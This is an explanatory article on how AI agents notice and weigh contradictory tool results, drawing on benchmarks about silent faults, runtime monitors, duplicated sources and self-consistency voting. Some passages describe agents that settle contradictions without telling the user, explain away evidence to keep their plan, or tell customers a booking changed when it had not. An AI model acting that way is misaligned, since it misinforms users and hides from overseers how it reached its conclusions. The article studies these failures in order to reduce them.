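# How AI agents should handle contradictory evidence from their own tools

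## How an agent comes to hold contradictory evidence

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It searches the web, runs code, queries a database or asks another model a question, then reads the result and picks its next step. A search result can contradict what the model learned in training, and a test can contradict a conclusion the agent reached ten steps earlier. The agent then has to handle the contradiction, usually in the middle of the task and often in a line or two of reasoning that the user may never read.

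### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this loop that later agents build on. They prompted a model to write a thought, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the resulting observation, and then write another thought. In their notation, the agent at step t chooses an action based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation and action so far, in order. A thought doesn't change the outside world and only adds to the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought. From then on, the model reads its own thought alongside the search results.

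Commercial agents work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model sends it a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, adds the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model writes its final message, which can take hundreds of calls. The full record of a run, from the first reasoning to the final answer, is called its trajectory.

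Codex builds each new prompt by adding to the end of the old one, which it leaves unchanged so that the server can reuse earlier computation. Therefore, if the agent writes "the cause is the database" at step 4 and retracts it at step 9, the model still reads both sentences at step 10.

The context therefore holds both tool results and the model's own verdicts on them as text. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mixture makes it hard to tell which facts still hold and which inferences still have support. The paper contrasts the mixture with the belief state of decision theory, bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ), which is the probability that the world is in state s at time t, given the history hₜ of actions and observations. An ideal reasoner updates this probability with each new observation and counts its previous opinion only as a summary of the observations behind it.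 A language model is not guaranteed to do this. After seeing two slow queries and its own sentence "the database is the bottleneck", it may treat the sentence as a third piece of evidence, although the sentence adds nothing to the two queries.

Long runs make this worse. A model can read only so much text at once, so agents compact their history by having the model summarise the run so far and continue from the summary. Anthropic says its coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs through this step and discards redundant tool outputs. A lighter method clears only old tool results, on the reasoning that the agent has little need to see the raw text again, though sometimes it does. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that inspects several files and concludes that a particular function makes a test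 fail. When a later check contradicts this, the agent has to work out which observations led it to blame the function and whether they allow another reading. A summary can keep the conclusion but lose those observations. Something similar happens when an agent hands part of the work to a second agent and gets back only a short digest of its findings.

### Four kinds of contradiction

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that face conflicting information, defines a knowledge conflict for a single fact v. A conflict exists when the probability that the model gives v from memory differs by more than some threshold from the probability that it gives v after reading the user's messages and the tool results. A conflict also exists when the messages and the results logically exclude each other. The paper offers this definition as a concept and does not compute it.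 Under either condition, a conflict can exist without the agent mentioning it.

The usual way to sort such conflicts is by where the conflicting information is found, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts this approach from earlier surveys. Context can contradict memory, one part of the context can contradict another, or memory can contradict itself, as when a model gives different answers to the same question when it is reworded. For an agent with tools, it helps to sort conflicts by what the tool result contradicts.

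A tool's output can contradict the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can state without any text to read. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which a supplied text names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, but the model's parametric knowledge has Andy Jassy in that role. Because parametric knowledge doesn't appear in the text, an agent that never consults it may copy the tool's answer without detecting the conflict. Much of the research on knowledge conflicts concerns contradictions between supplied text and parametric knowledge, mostly in plain question answering.

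One tool's output can contradict another's. In a task from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a briefing on a policy file and asks the agent to confirm first that 2024 is the approved version. The file's metadata lists 2024, but the registry lists 2025. Both values are in the agent's context. Some contradictions of this kind can be resolved on inspection because one record is older than the other, as when a contact list and a contact history hold different phone numbers for the same person.

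A tool result can contradict what the user said. In one scenario from Lyu and colleagues, a customer gives an email address that matches an account but a name that doesn't match it. This matters for more than accuracy, because the customer may not be the account holder.

Finally, a tool result can contradict the agent's own earlier conclusion, as when the coding agent blames a function for the failing test, but the test still fails after the function is removed. This kind of contradiction depends on the agent working in a loop, where it draws conclusions and then receives new results. Because the agent based its conclusion on earlier tool results, the new result conflicts with those results combined with an inference. The usual scheme would classify this as a contradiction within the context, like a disagreement between two documents, which is accurate but leaves out that the agent wrote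 one of the conflicting statements.

### A slow website

Suppose a shop's website has become slow, and the user asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent reads the code for the slowest page, sees that the page sends dozens of queries to the database, and concludes that the database is slowing the site. It plans to move the database to a larger server, but first it checks two more tools. A metrics tool, which measures how busy each machine is, shows normal load on the database. A log tool, which returns messages that the site's software has recorded, shows timeouts on calls to the database.

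The metrics contradict the agent's conclusion and appear to contradict the logs, which fit the conclusion well. Both tools could be right. A query that locks a table makes other queries wait, and waiting takes hardly any processing power. The website may open too few connections, so requests queue before they reach the database. An hourly average can hide a two-minute spike, or the metrics tool may be reading the backup machine. A larger server might help with the spike but would do little about the lock or the shortage of connections.

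The agent has at least four ways to respond:

| Response | What the agent writes in its reasoning | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the metrics away | "Averages hide short spikes, so the database is still the cause." | "The database was too busy. I have moved it to a larger server." |
| Switch silently | "Load is normal, so it must be the page code." | "The page code is slowing the site. I have rewritten it." |
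| Check again | "A lock would explain both results. I will look at lock waits during the timeouts." | Nothing until the new result arrives. |
| Report the disagreement | "I cannot reconcile these results." | "I suspected the database, and the logs show timeouts on calls to it, but its load is normal. I have changed nothing so far." |

Averages do hide spikes, so explaining the metrics away sounds plausible, but the agent didn't test that explanation, which it could have done by asking for minute-by-minute figures. Silently switching to a new explanation ignores the timeouts as completely as the other response ignores the load figures, even though it looks more open-minded. It also leaves a user who saw an earlier progress note blaming the database unable to find out why the agent changed its explanation.

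Checking again does little to resolve a contradiction if the new check cannot distinguish between the possible explanations, as when another search of the logs would only turn up more timeouts. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that was investigating a slow inventory service and could not tell whether requests were waiting for a database or whether the service itself was slow to process them. Further log searches did not separate the two explanations. Their system, which tracks open questions and detects when an agent has stopped making progress on them, then required evidence that would do so. After three more unproductive steps, the agent looked at processor activity, found that it had risen during the incident, and leaned towards the service's own processing as the explanation.

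Reporting the disagreement takes some of the user's time, and when an agent should report it is a separate question. An agent can check first, then report what it found and what still conflicts.

### Noticing, settling and saying so

Anyone judging these responses can easily confuse three questions: whether the agent noticed the contradiction, whether it resolved it correctly, and whether it reported it.

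An agent can have two results in its context without noticing that they disagree. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests agents whose task conflicts with something already using a resource they need, counts a conflict as recognised only when the agent connects what it observed to the specific conflict. Receiving an error message without interpreting it does not count. In the website example, the load figures and the timeouts could appear three lines apart with no sign that the agent compared them. The agent would then go ahead with the larger server and give the user the same message as the agent that explained the metrics away.

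*ClashBench* has a separate label for telling the user, which applies only when the agent does so in a message the user can see, not in hidden reasoning, however frank.

An agent settles a contradiction correctly when its conclusion matches the evidence, which sometimes leaves the matter undecided. An answer can sound balanced without meeting that standard. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicting instructions rather than tool results, but its method of coding responses can be used for both. Lee and colleagues gave models two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller, and no rule for choosing between them. They recorded whether each response acknowledged the conflict, how it resolved it (one side wins, a compromise, separate answers for each side, a refusal, or no resolution), and how far it leaned to either side on a scale from −2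 to +2. Scoring the lean separately makes it possible to identify answers that take the form of a compromise but still favour one side. "The database is mostly to blame, though the page code may contribute" would be such an answer, since it leaves the plan to buy a larger server unchanged. They also asked each model directly whether the two personas were compatible, which helps to separate a model that misses a conflict from one that can recognise it but leaves it out of the answer.

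Silent resolution means settling a contradiction without telling the user it existed. It includes both explaining the metrics away and switching silently, even when the agent settles the contradiction correctly. Lee and colleagues call the equivalent behavior with conflicting instructions "silent arbitration."

Direction-preserving resolution (a descriptive label, not an established technical term) means settling a contradiction so that the agent's existing conclusion or plan survives, whichever way the evidence points. A single run can rarely establish it, because an agent may also keep its conclusion when a good check supports it. A better test is to run the same agent with the evidence reversed. Suppose an agent suspects the database and dismisses metrics showing low load because averages can mislead. If it would have accepted metrics showing high load without raising that doubt, it would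 have blamed the database whatever the metrics showed.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues reasoning failures in language models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, and two of its labels are the nearest established ones to direction-preserving resolution. "Failure to update belief" means not revising or retracting a claim that later evidence contradicts. "Anchoring bias" means fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. Both only partly overlap with direction-preserving resolution. Anchoring can occur without any contradiction, and an agent can preserve its direction for other reasons, for instance because compaction removed the observations that supported a different cause. An agent may also preserve its direction openly, for example by reporting the load figures and the timeouts in full and still buying the larger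 server.

The final answer alone does not show how an agent handled conflicting evidence. Suppose the database really was too busy, in short spikes that the average had hidden. An agent that explained the metrics away, one that never noticed the conflict, and one that asked for minute-by-minute figures would all name the right cause. A scorer who compares answers with the known cause would give all three full marks, although only the last would have found out if the cause had been a lock. Riddell and colleagues criticise existing evaluations of fault diagnosis because they mostly score the final output and give little insight into how the agent reached it. When Yao and colleagues read through a sample of trajectories by hand, they labelled a correct answer a false positive if it rested on invented facts or reasoning. In the inventory case, the agent's final diagnosis, memory pressure in the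 inventory service, matched the benchmark's label, but Luo and colleagues note that the processor evidence did not uniquely determine that type of fault. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, since an agent can check everything within its reach and still go wrong because the logs were incomplete.

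## Noticing that a tool result is wrong

Some tool failures are easy to see, such as a search that times out, a program that returns an error message, or a database query that returns nothing when the agent expected rows. Others look like ordinary answers. The tool might return last week's price, a list with one entry missing, or the record of a different company with a similar name. Because these results are correctly formatted, the agent can notice the error only by comparing them with other information it has.

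*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) calls a wrong tool result that comes without an error message a "silent" error. It treats detecting the error as the first step, before finding its source and planning a way around it. When the researchers gave language models a broken calculator, the models often accepted its wrong answers.

A tool that works correctly can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools left search limits and result caps out of their printed text. An agent that reads a list of twenty documents can't tell whether there are only twenty or the search stopped there. In one test, models checking the agent's answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90. After Jeffries added the missing details to the tool's text, the models rejected the wrong answers all 90 times.

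### Error messages and wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond when a tool call visibly fails and when it returns a wrong result. The 24 tasks came from a benchmark whose environments, such as a file system and a travel booking service, run as working programs. In each run, a layer between the agent and its tools corrupted one call and left later calls alone. The three "loud" faults were a timeout, a missing tool, and an error about a renamed parameter. The "quiet" fault let the call succeed but altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

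Six models made 1,920 runs, some without any fault. A separate model then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It did not know which runs had a fault.

| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| A well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
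| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The three loud faults came within a point of each other, although a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. This suggests that agents mostly react to the error message itself. Other benchmarks show the same weakness. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models in *ToolRobustBench* and found that altering tool outputs did more damage than altering tool descriptions, the user's request or the running conditions. On *ToolMaze*, a benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents' recovery rate was about 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for reported ones.

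More deliberation did not help in Kraishan's runs, which compared three reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often. The detection gap was clear for Qwen (16.6 points), but it depended on the statistical model for Claude and could be chance for DeepSeek. Kraishan counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but said nothing, so some of the reasoning models may have changed their next action because they had noticed a fault.

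Kraishan then added a line to the system prompt of one Claude pair, telling the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, but both increases could be due to chance. Detection of wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

That null result comes from testing one sentence on two closely related models. Zhu and colleagues had more success with a longer prompt, which warned that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. On tasks with a single silent fault, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. The advice on recovery may explain part of the difference, since an agent told how to handle a bad result has more reason to look for one.

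### Reading a detection rate

Agents in Kraishan's study also objected to 26.8% of correct results. The 58.8% detection rate is hard to interpret without that figure, because an agent that objected to everything would detect every fault.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and five return wrong values. At Kraishan's rates, it objects to about three of the five wrong results (5 × 0.588 = 2.9) and about 25 of the 95 correct ones (95 × 0.268 = 25.5), so about one objection in ten is justified. An operator who investigated every objection would spend most of the time on correct results and still miss about two of the five errors.

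The baseline also helps estimate how many wrong values the agent noticed because they were wrong. If it would have objected to 26.8% of them regardless of whether they were wrong, the errors account for the other 32 percentage points of its objection rate. That is about 44% of the 73.2% it would otherwise have accepted.

Some of these false alarms may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of the runs they both labelled. Kraishan left out of the baseline any runs where the environment itself produced an error, such as a failed login, because objecting to a real error is correct.

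### Correct answers without noticing

An agent can also receive a bad tool result, never mention it, and still reach the right answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They produced 3,175 altered runs using three models and six kinds of change.

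The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, it answered correctly but did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. The choice of model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering 94–98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71–78%.

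The experiment shows that one bad result often does little harm to the final answer, but not that the agent noticed the bad result. The tools returned unaltered results again after the replacement, so an agent that never doubted the bad result could still find the right page in its next search. The sample also included only runs that had succeeded before the replacement, so it leaves out questions the model could not originally answer.

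Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much later evidence helps in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They ran a small Qwen model on HotpotQA and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 44.8 with clean evidence and 39.1 when a misleading early result was followed by clean ones. It scored 22.3 with no evidence, but only 9.5 when every search returned plausible but wrong text. If it had been good at spotting wrong text, it should have scored at least 22.3 there too. Models can also answer correctly from memory, as GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no evidence.

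An agent can repair a fault by accident. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted at most one tool call per mathematics problem and made the agent reconsider its answer before submitting it. In 11 of 55 runs, the agent repeated the same call and received the true value because the fault had already passed. Some agents recomputed the value and corrected it without saying that the tool had been wrong, so an agent that doesn't mention an error may still have caught it. An agent may also note the conflict in its reasoning but not tell the user.

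An agent that relies on a wrong result may never have seen anything that contradicted it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline booking system that reported a successful change but left the reservation as it was. Reading the reservation again would have exposed the fault. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, typically by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Only 17 of those agents had seen that the reservation was unchanged before relying on the report. Another 27 saw this afterwards, and 57 never reread the reservation.

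Those 17 agents had the evidence and relied on the report anyway, whereas the other 84 needed to check sooner. A prompt to "be sceptical" might help the 17, but the 84 need a rule that makes an agent read a record back after changing it. In a paired test, He et al. removed a cue to reread the reservation. Without the cue, the agent reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

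Recovery rates need a baseline for the same reason as detection rates. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a corrupted value matched a clean run 60.4% of the time, which is within the normal variation between runs. A missing tool lowered the figure to 39.9%. A corrupted value may do more harm than this comparison shows, because the comparison covers only changes to the environment. An agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user misinforms the user without changing the environment.

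### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

An agent should first check that the value has the right type and falls in a possible range. For example, a stock count cannot be negative, and a car cannot hold more fuel than its tank. The agent should also check that fields in the same result are consistent. He and colleagues changed the return date in flight reservations to an earlier day that conflicted with the outbound flight shown in the same result. The agent relied on the false date in all 149 runs, though it could have caught the error by comparing the two dates, without another tool call.

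Next, the agent can compare the result with earlier records. A list may have lost an item since the agent last read it, or a company's stock symbol may not match the company the user asked about. The difference could be a real change, such as sold inventory or a customer's new address, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. The agent also needs the earlier record in its context to make the comparison, which is a reason to keep key values when it summarises a long run.

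The third check is to work the answer out again, preferably by another method. In one of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's examples, a tool evaluated 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and returned 88/5. The agent did the arithmetic itself, got 16, and repeated the call to confirm it. In another, the tool gave only one solution, 8, to x² − 11x + 24 = 0. The agent expected two, factored the equation as (x − 3)(x − 8) = 0, and found the missing solution, 3. Using another method is safer than repeating the call, because a repeated call can expose a temporary fault but not a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time.

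Agents often skip this check when it is optional. With corrupted results and no checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. Both reached 100% when Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made them reconsider every answer before submitting it. When the agents could choose whether to call a verifier, they scored between 79% and 85%. They called one version of the verifier in 7 of 54 runs and another in 19 of 55, and their final answers were usually correct when they did. With the compulsory step, each model wrongly distrusted a correct tool result in only one of 31 runs with uncorrupted results. But the problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and reconsidering will help less when the agent cannot work out the answer itself.

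Finally, the agent can write down what it expects before it makes the call. In the slow-website example, it might write, "If the database is overloaded, its processor load should be above 80% during the timeouts." A reading of 30% would then contradict a sentence already in the context, and the agent would have to address the conflict. Kraishan's prompt also had the agent consider its expectations, but only after the result had arrived, when an agent can easily decide that it expected what it got. Kraishan did not test predictions written in advance, so the case for them rests on this argument. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the tool failed or the agent misunderstood the problem.

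### Checking results outside the model

A separate program can run the simpler checks after every call. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from runs without faults and keeps only those that hold in every example it has seen. For example, a rule might be that a price is always positive, that an order's status comes from a short list, that a start date never falls after an end date, or that one field is always a fixed function of another. When a result breaks a rule, the program passes the result on unchanged and attaches a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use, though the agent can ignore the note.

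In a test on the harder *ToolMaze* tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. If five of 100 calls returned wrong values, it would raise about five flags, four of them justified. An earlier version that checked only the format of results caught 55% of faults and flagged 18% of correct results. On the same 100 calls, it would raise about 20 flags, fewer than three of them justified. These figures show that when most results are correct, the false-alarm rate must be low for most flags to be justified. They can't be used to compare the monitor with an unaided agent, because the faults and tasks differ from Kraishan's.

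The notes raised the share of tasks that agents completed from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. All agents, with or without the monitor, already had a prompt telling them to inspect unexpected tool outputs. The useful part of the note was the list of other tools. Without the list, agents did no better than with no monitor, and restoring it added 11.4 points. A more detailed description of the fault made no measurable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Agents that learn a result is bad may still fail because they don't know where else to get the information.

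A monitor can catch only what its rules describe. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested theirs on faults written without reference to its rules and based on a published account of failures in a working system, and detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that a rule about structured values could express, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. A cached error page that reads like an article or a search result about the wrong person would be hard for it to catch. The monitor did not improve completion on these tasks, most of which the agents finished anyway. The corrupted value spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two thirds of the runs where it spread still passed.

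The notes can also do harm. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the monitored and unmonitored agents completed the same number of tasks, but each completed five that the other did not. Where faults are rare, an operator should measure these effects on ordinary traffic before relying on the monitor.

### Ignoring a result and never asking for one

When an agent's answer contradicts a tool, the agent may have read the result and ignored it, or it may never have called the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these two cases with 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. In the tasks that need a tool, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model probably remembers.

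In the test, the model first sees the question and decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the program supplies the prepared result and the model must write its answer without further calls. Soni labels a run "Tool-Skip" if the model made no valid call, "Result-Ignore" if it called the tool but did not use the result, and "Output-Fabrication" if its answer added invented details to the result.

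Similar overall scores can hide different problems:

| Model | Used the result correctly | Never called the tool | Ignored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% |

For 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison, skipping the tool call was a more common failure than ignoring its result. Better handling of conflicting evidence would help little when a model skips the call, because no tool result enters the context. Llama-3.1-8B ignored results more often than it skipped calls, and it also called tools on 98% of the tasks that did not need them.

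*ToolFailBench* always treats the tool's value as correct, so an agent that believed every result could get a perfect score. The same agent would miss every wrong value in Kraishan's test. The second step also prevents a model that doubts a surprising value from checking it with another call. To find out whether an agent can tell good results from bad ones, a developer therefore has to test it on both surprising values that are correct and plausible values that are wrong.

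## Working out how much weight each source deserves

An agent that notices a contradiction has to decide how far to trust each side. In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer based on how reliable each source is and whether two sources could be wrong for the same reason. An agent rarely has the numbers for this calculation, but it should still try to find out what it can about both factors.

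### One tool against memory

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. From memory, the model gives A an 80% chance, which is odds of 4 to 1. A tool then returns B. Bayes' rule says how to update the odds:

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(tool returns B, if A is true) / P(tool returns B, if B is true)

If the tool is right 95% of the time, the fraction is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds of A fall from 4:1 to 4:19, and its probability falls to about 17%. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the fraction is 0.30/0.70, the odds become 12:7, and A stays ahead at about 63%. The odds are even when the tool is as reliable as the memory, which here means right 80% of the time. If the tool is less reliable than that, the agent should keep A, but with less confidence than before.

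This calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the tool and the memory make independent errors, and that the agent knows how reliable each source is.

The first assumption matters least. If there are eleven possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones, the odds still favor A over B by 12 to 7 after the 70% tool returns B. The other nine answers have a combined probability of about 12%, so A's probability is 55%.

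An agent's own judgment may not be an independent check on a source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. Tests that plant arbitrary wrong values, such as the broken-calculator test in *Tools Fail*, can miss these errors.

An agent usually has to guess how reliable a tool is. If it thinks the tool is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 70% of the time, it should treat the tool as right 82.5% of the time, which puts A at 46%. The estimate should also be specific to the question, because a search engine that is reliable on capital cities may be poor on last week's prices. Labels are weak evidence of reliability, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that models change how much weight they give a message based on its claimed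 source, even when nothing confirms the claim.

### A second tool that agrees

Suppose a second tool, also right 70% of the time, returns B as well. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, the agent multiplies the odds by 3/7 again, and B becomes the more likely answer. If both tools read the same database, the second answer was certain to match the first, so it adds no evidence.

| What the agent has | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
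|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One tool returns B, right 95% of the time | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| One tool returns B, right 80% of the time | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One tool returns B, right 70% of the time | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| Two independent 70% tools return B | 36 to 49 | 42% |
| Two 70% tools return B from the same source | 12 to 7 | 63% |

In both of the last two rows, the agent sees two results that give B. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can give the right probability in both cases from the results alone, so the agent has to find out where the results came from.

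Many sources are only partly independent of each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that both relied on one wire-service report would give him slightly more evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but less than two newspapers with their own reporters.

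*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much agreeing reports from one source are worth when their errors are correlated. In its set-up, two sources issue three reports each, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between the errors of reports from the same source ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies). Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports at a correlation of 0, about 1.7 at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6 and one at 1. In the example above, a second tool worth half an independent report would bring A down to about 53%.

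They then gave the reports to four models, with a full description of how the reports arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source only once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, because they followed it and ignored four of the six reports. Strong models can evidently do this arithmetic when told how the sources depend on each other, but an agent reading search results seldom gets that information.

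### Copied pages and repeated calls

Copies are common on the web. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and found that 18.9% matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked many of the matching articles. Of 150 matches they labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate.

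In another experiment, four models read false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against memory. After one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. After three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story made no significant difference for either model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three reprints, but none when a note identified them as reprints. Rewording misled it more. It accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story.

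For models that ignore such notes, a developer can remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, showing the model only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Comparing wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the rewrites by language models, so the filter needs other tests too. A second test, which checked for names that were not in the earlier report, caught most of those rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source.

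Schuster (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference.

If an agent repeats a tool call and gets the same answer, a temporary fault is less likely, but the answer could still come from an outdated cache or a bug that affects every call.

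### Voting among samples

Self-consistency voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a model's own answers as the sources. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early success in which 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

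Voting across a model's samples works when the wrong answers differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win if every wrong answer is rarer. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of samples, a vote over many samples will almost always select it, while a single sample would be right 30% of the time.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Taking a model's most common answer instead of a single one lowered the chance of being correct on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by three or four points, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. Agreement among the samples was a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was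 right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but their errors are more often identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. The chance that two wrong answers to a problem were identical rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The benefit of voting did not clearly shrink, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the vote was in doubt. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain vote.

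Taking more samples can't remove an error that all of them share. Althoubi describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues on questions where fifteen samples all gave the same wrong answer. A method that detects errors by looking for disagreement did worse than chance on those questions.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If votes have a correlation of γ, n voters give a result as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, a number that never reaches 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.2, ten voters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under five. If a shared cause misleads most of the voters, adding more voters makes the wrong result more certain.

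Polling different models doesn't guarantee independent answers either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because a plain vote also gives weak models the same weight as the best one.

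### When tools contradict each other

An agent can use the same odds calculation when its tools disagree. Suppose two answers, A and B, start out equally likely. A tool that is right 95% of the time returns A, and three independent tools that are each right 70% of the time return B. The first result multiplies the odds of A by 19, and the other three together divide them by about 12.7. A is still more likely, at about 60%, even though three of the four tools returned B.

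It is natural to favor the answer that the most sources support. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of unambiguous questions brought up conflicting answers in Google's top ten results. Their human annotators most often chose the answer with the most support, but at least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases.

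The agent also has to detect the conflict, and older models often missed it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of passages that supported different answers and asked models whether each pair conflicted (*ECon*). When a model reported a conflict, it was usually right, but GPT-4 found only 66% of the conflicts between single sentences, and Claude 3 Haiku found 54%. When two longer passages differed on one fact out of four, Haiku detected the conflict 39% of the time, compared with 83% when they differed on three. Newer models may do better, but small differences in long passages are the main concern.

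Cheng and colleagues had two Claude 3 models answer 120 questions using conflicting passages. Haiku picked a side without giving a good reason in 38% of cases and Sonnet in 24%. Both did this more often when one of the passages matched an answer they already had.

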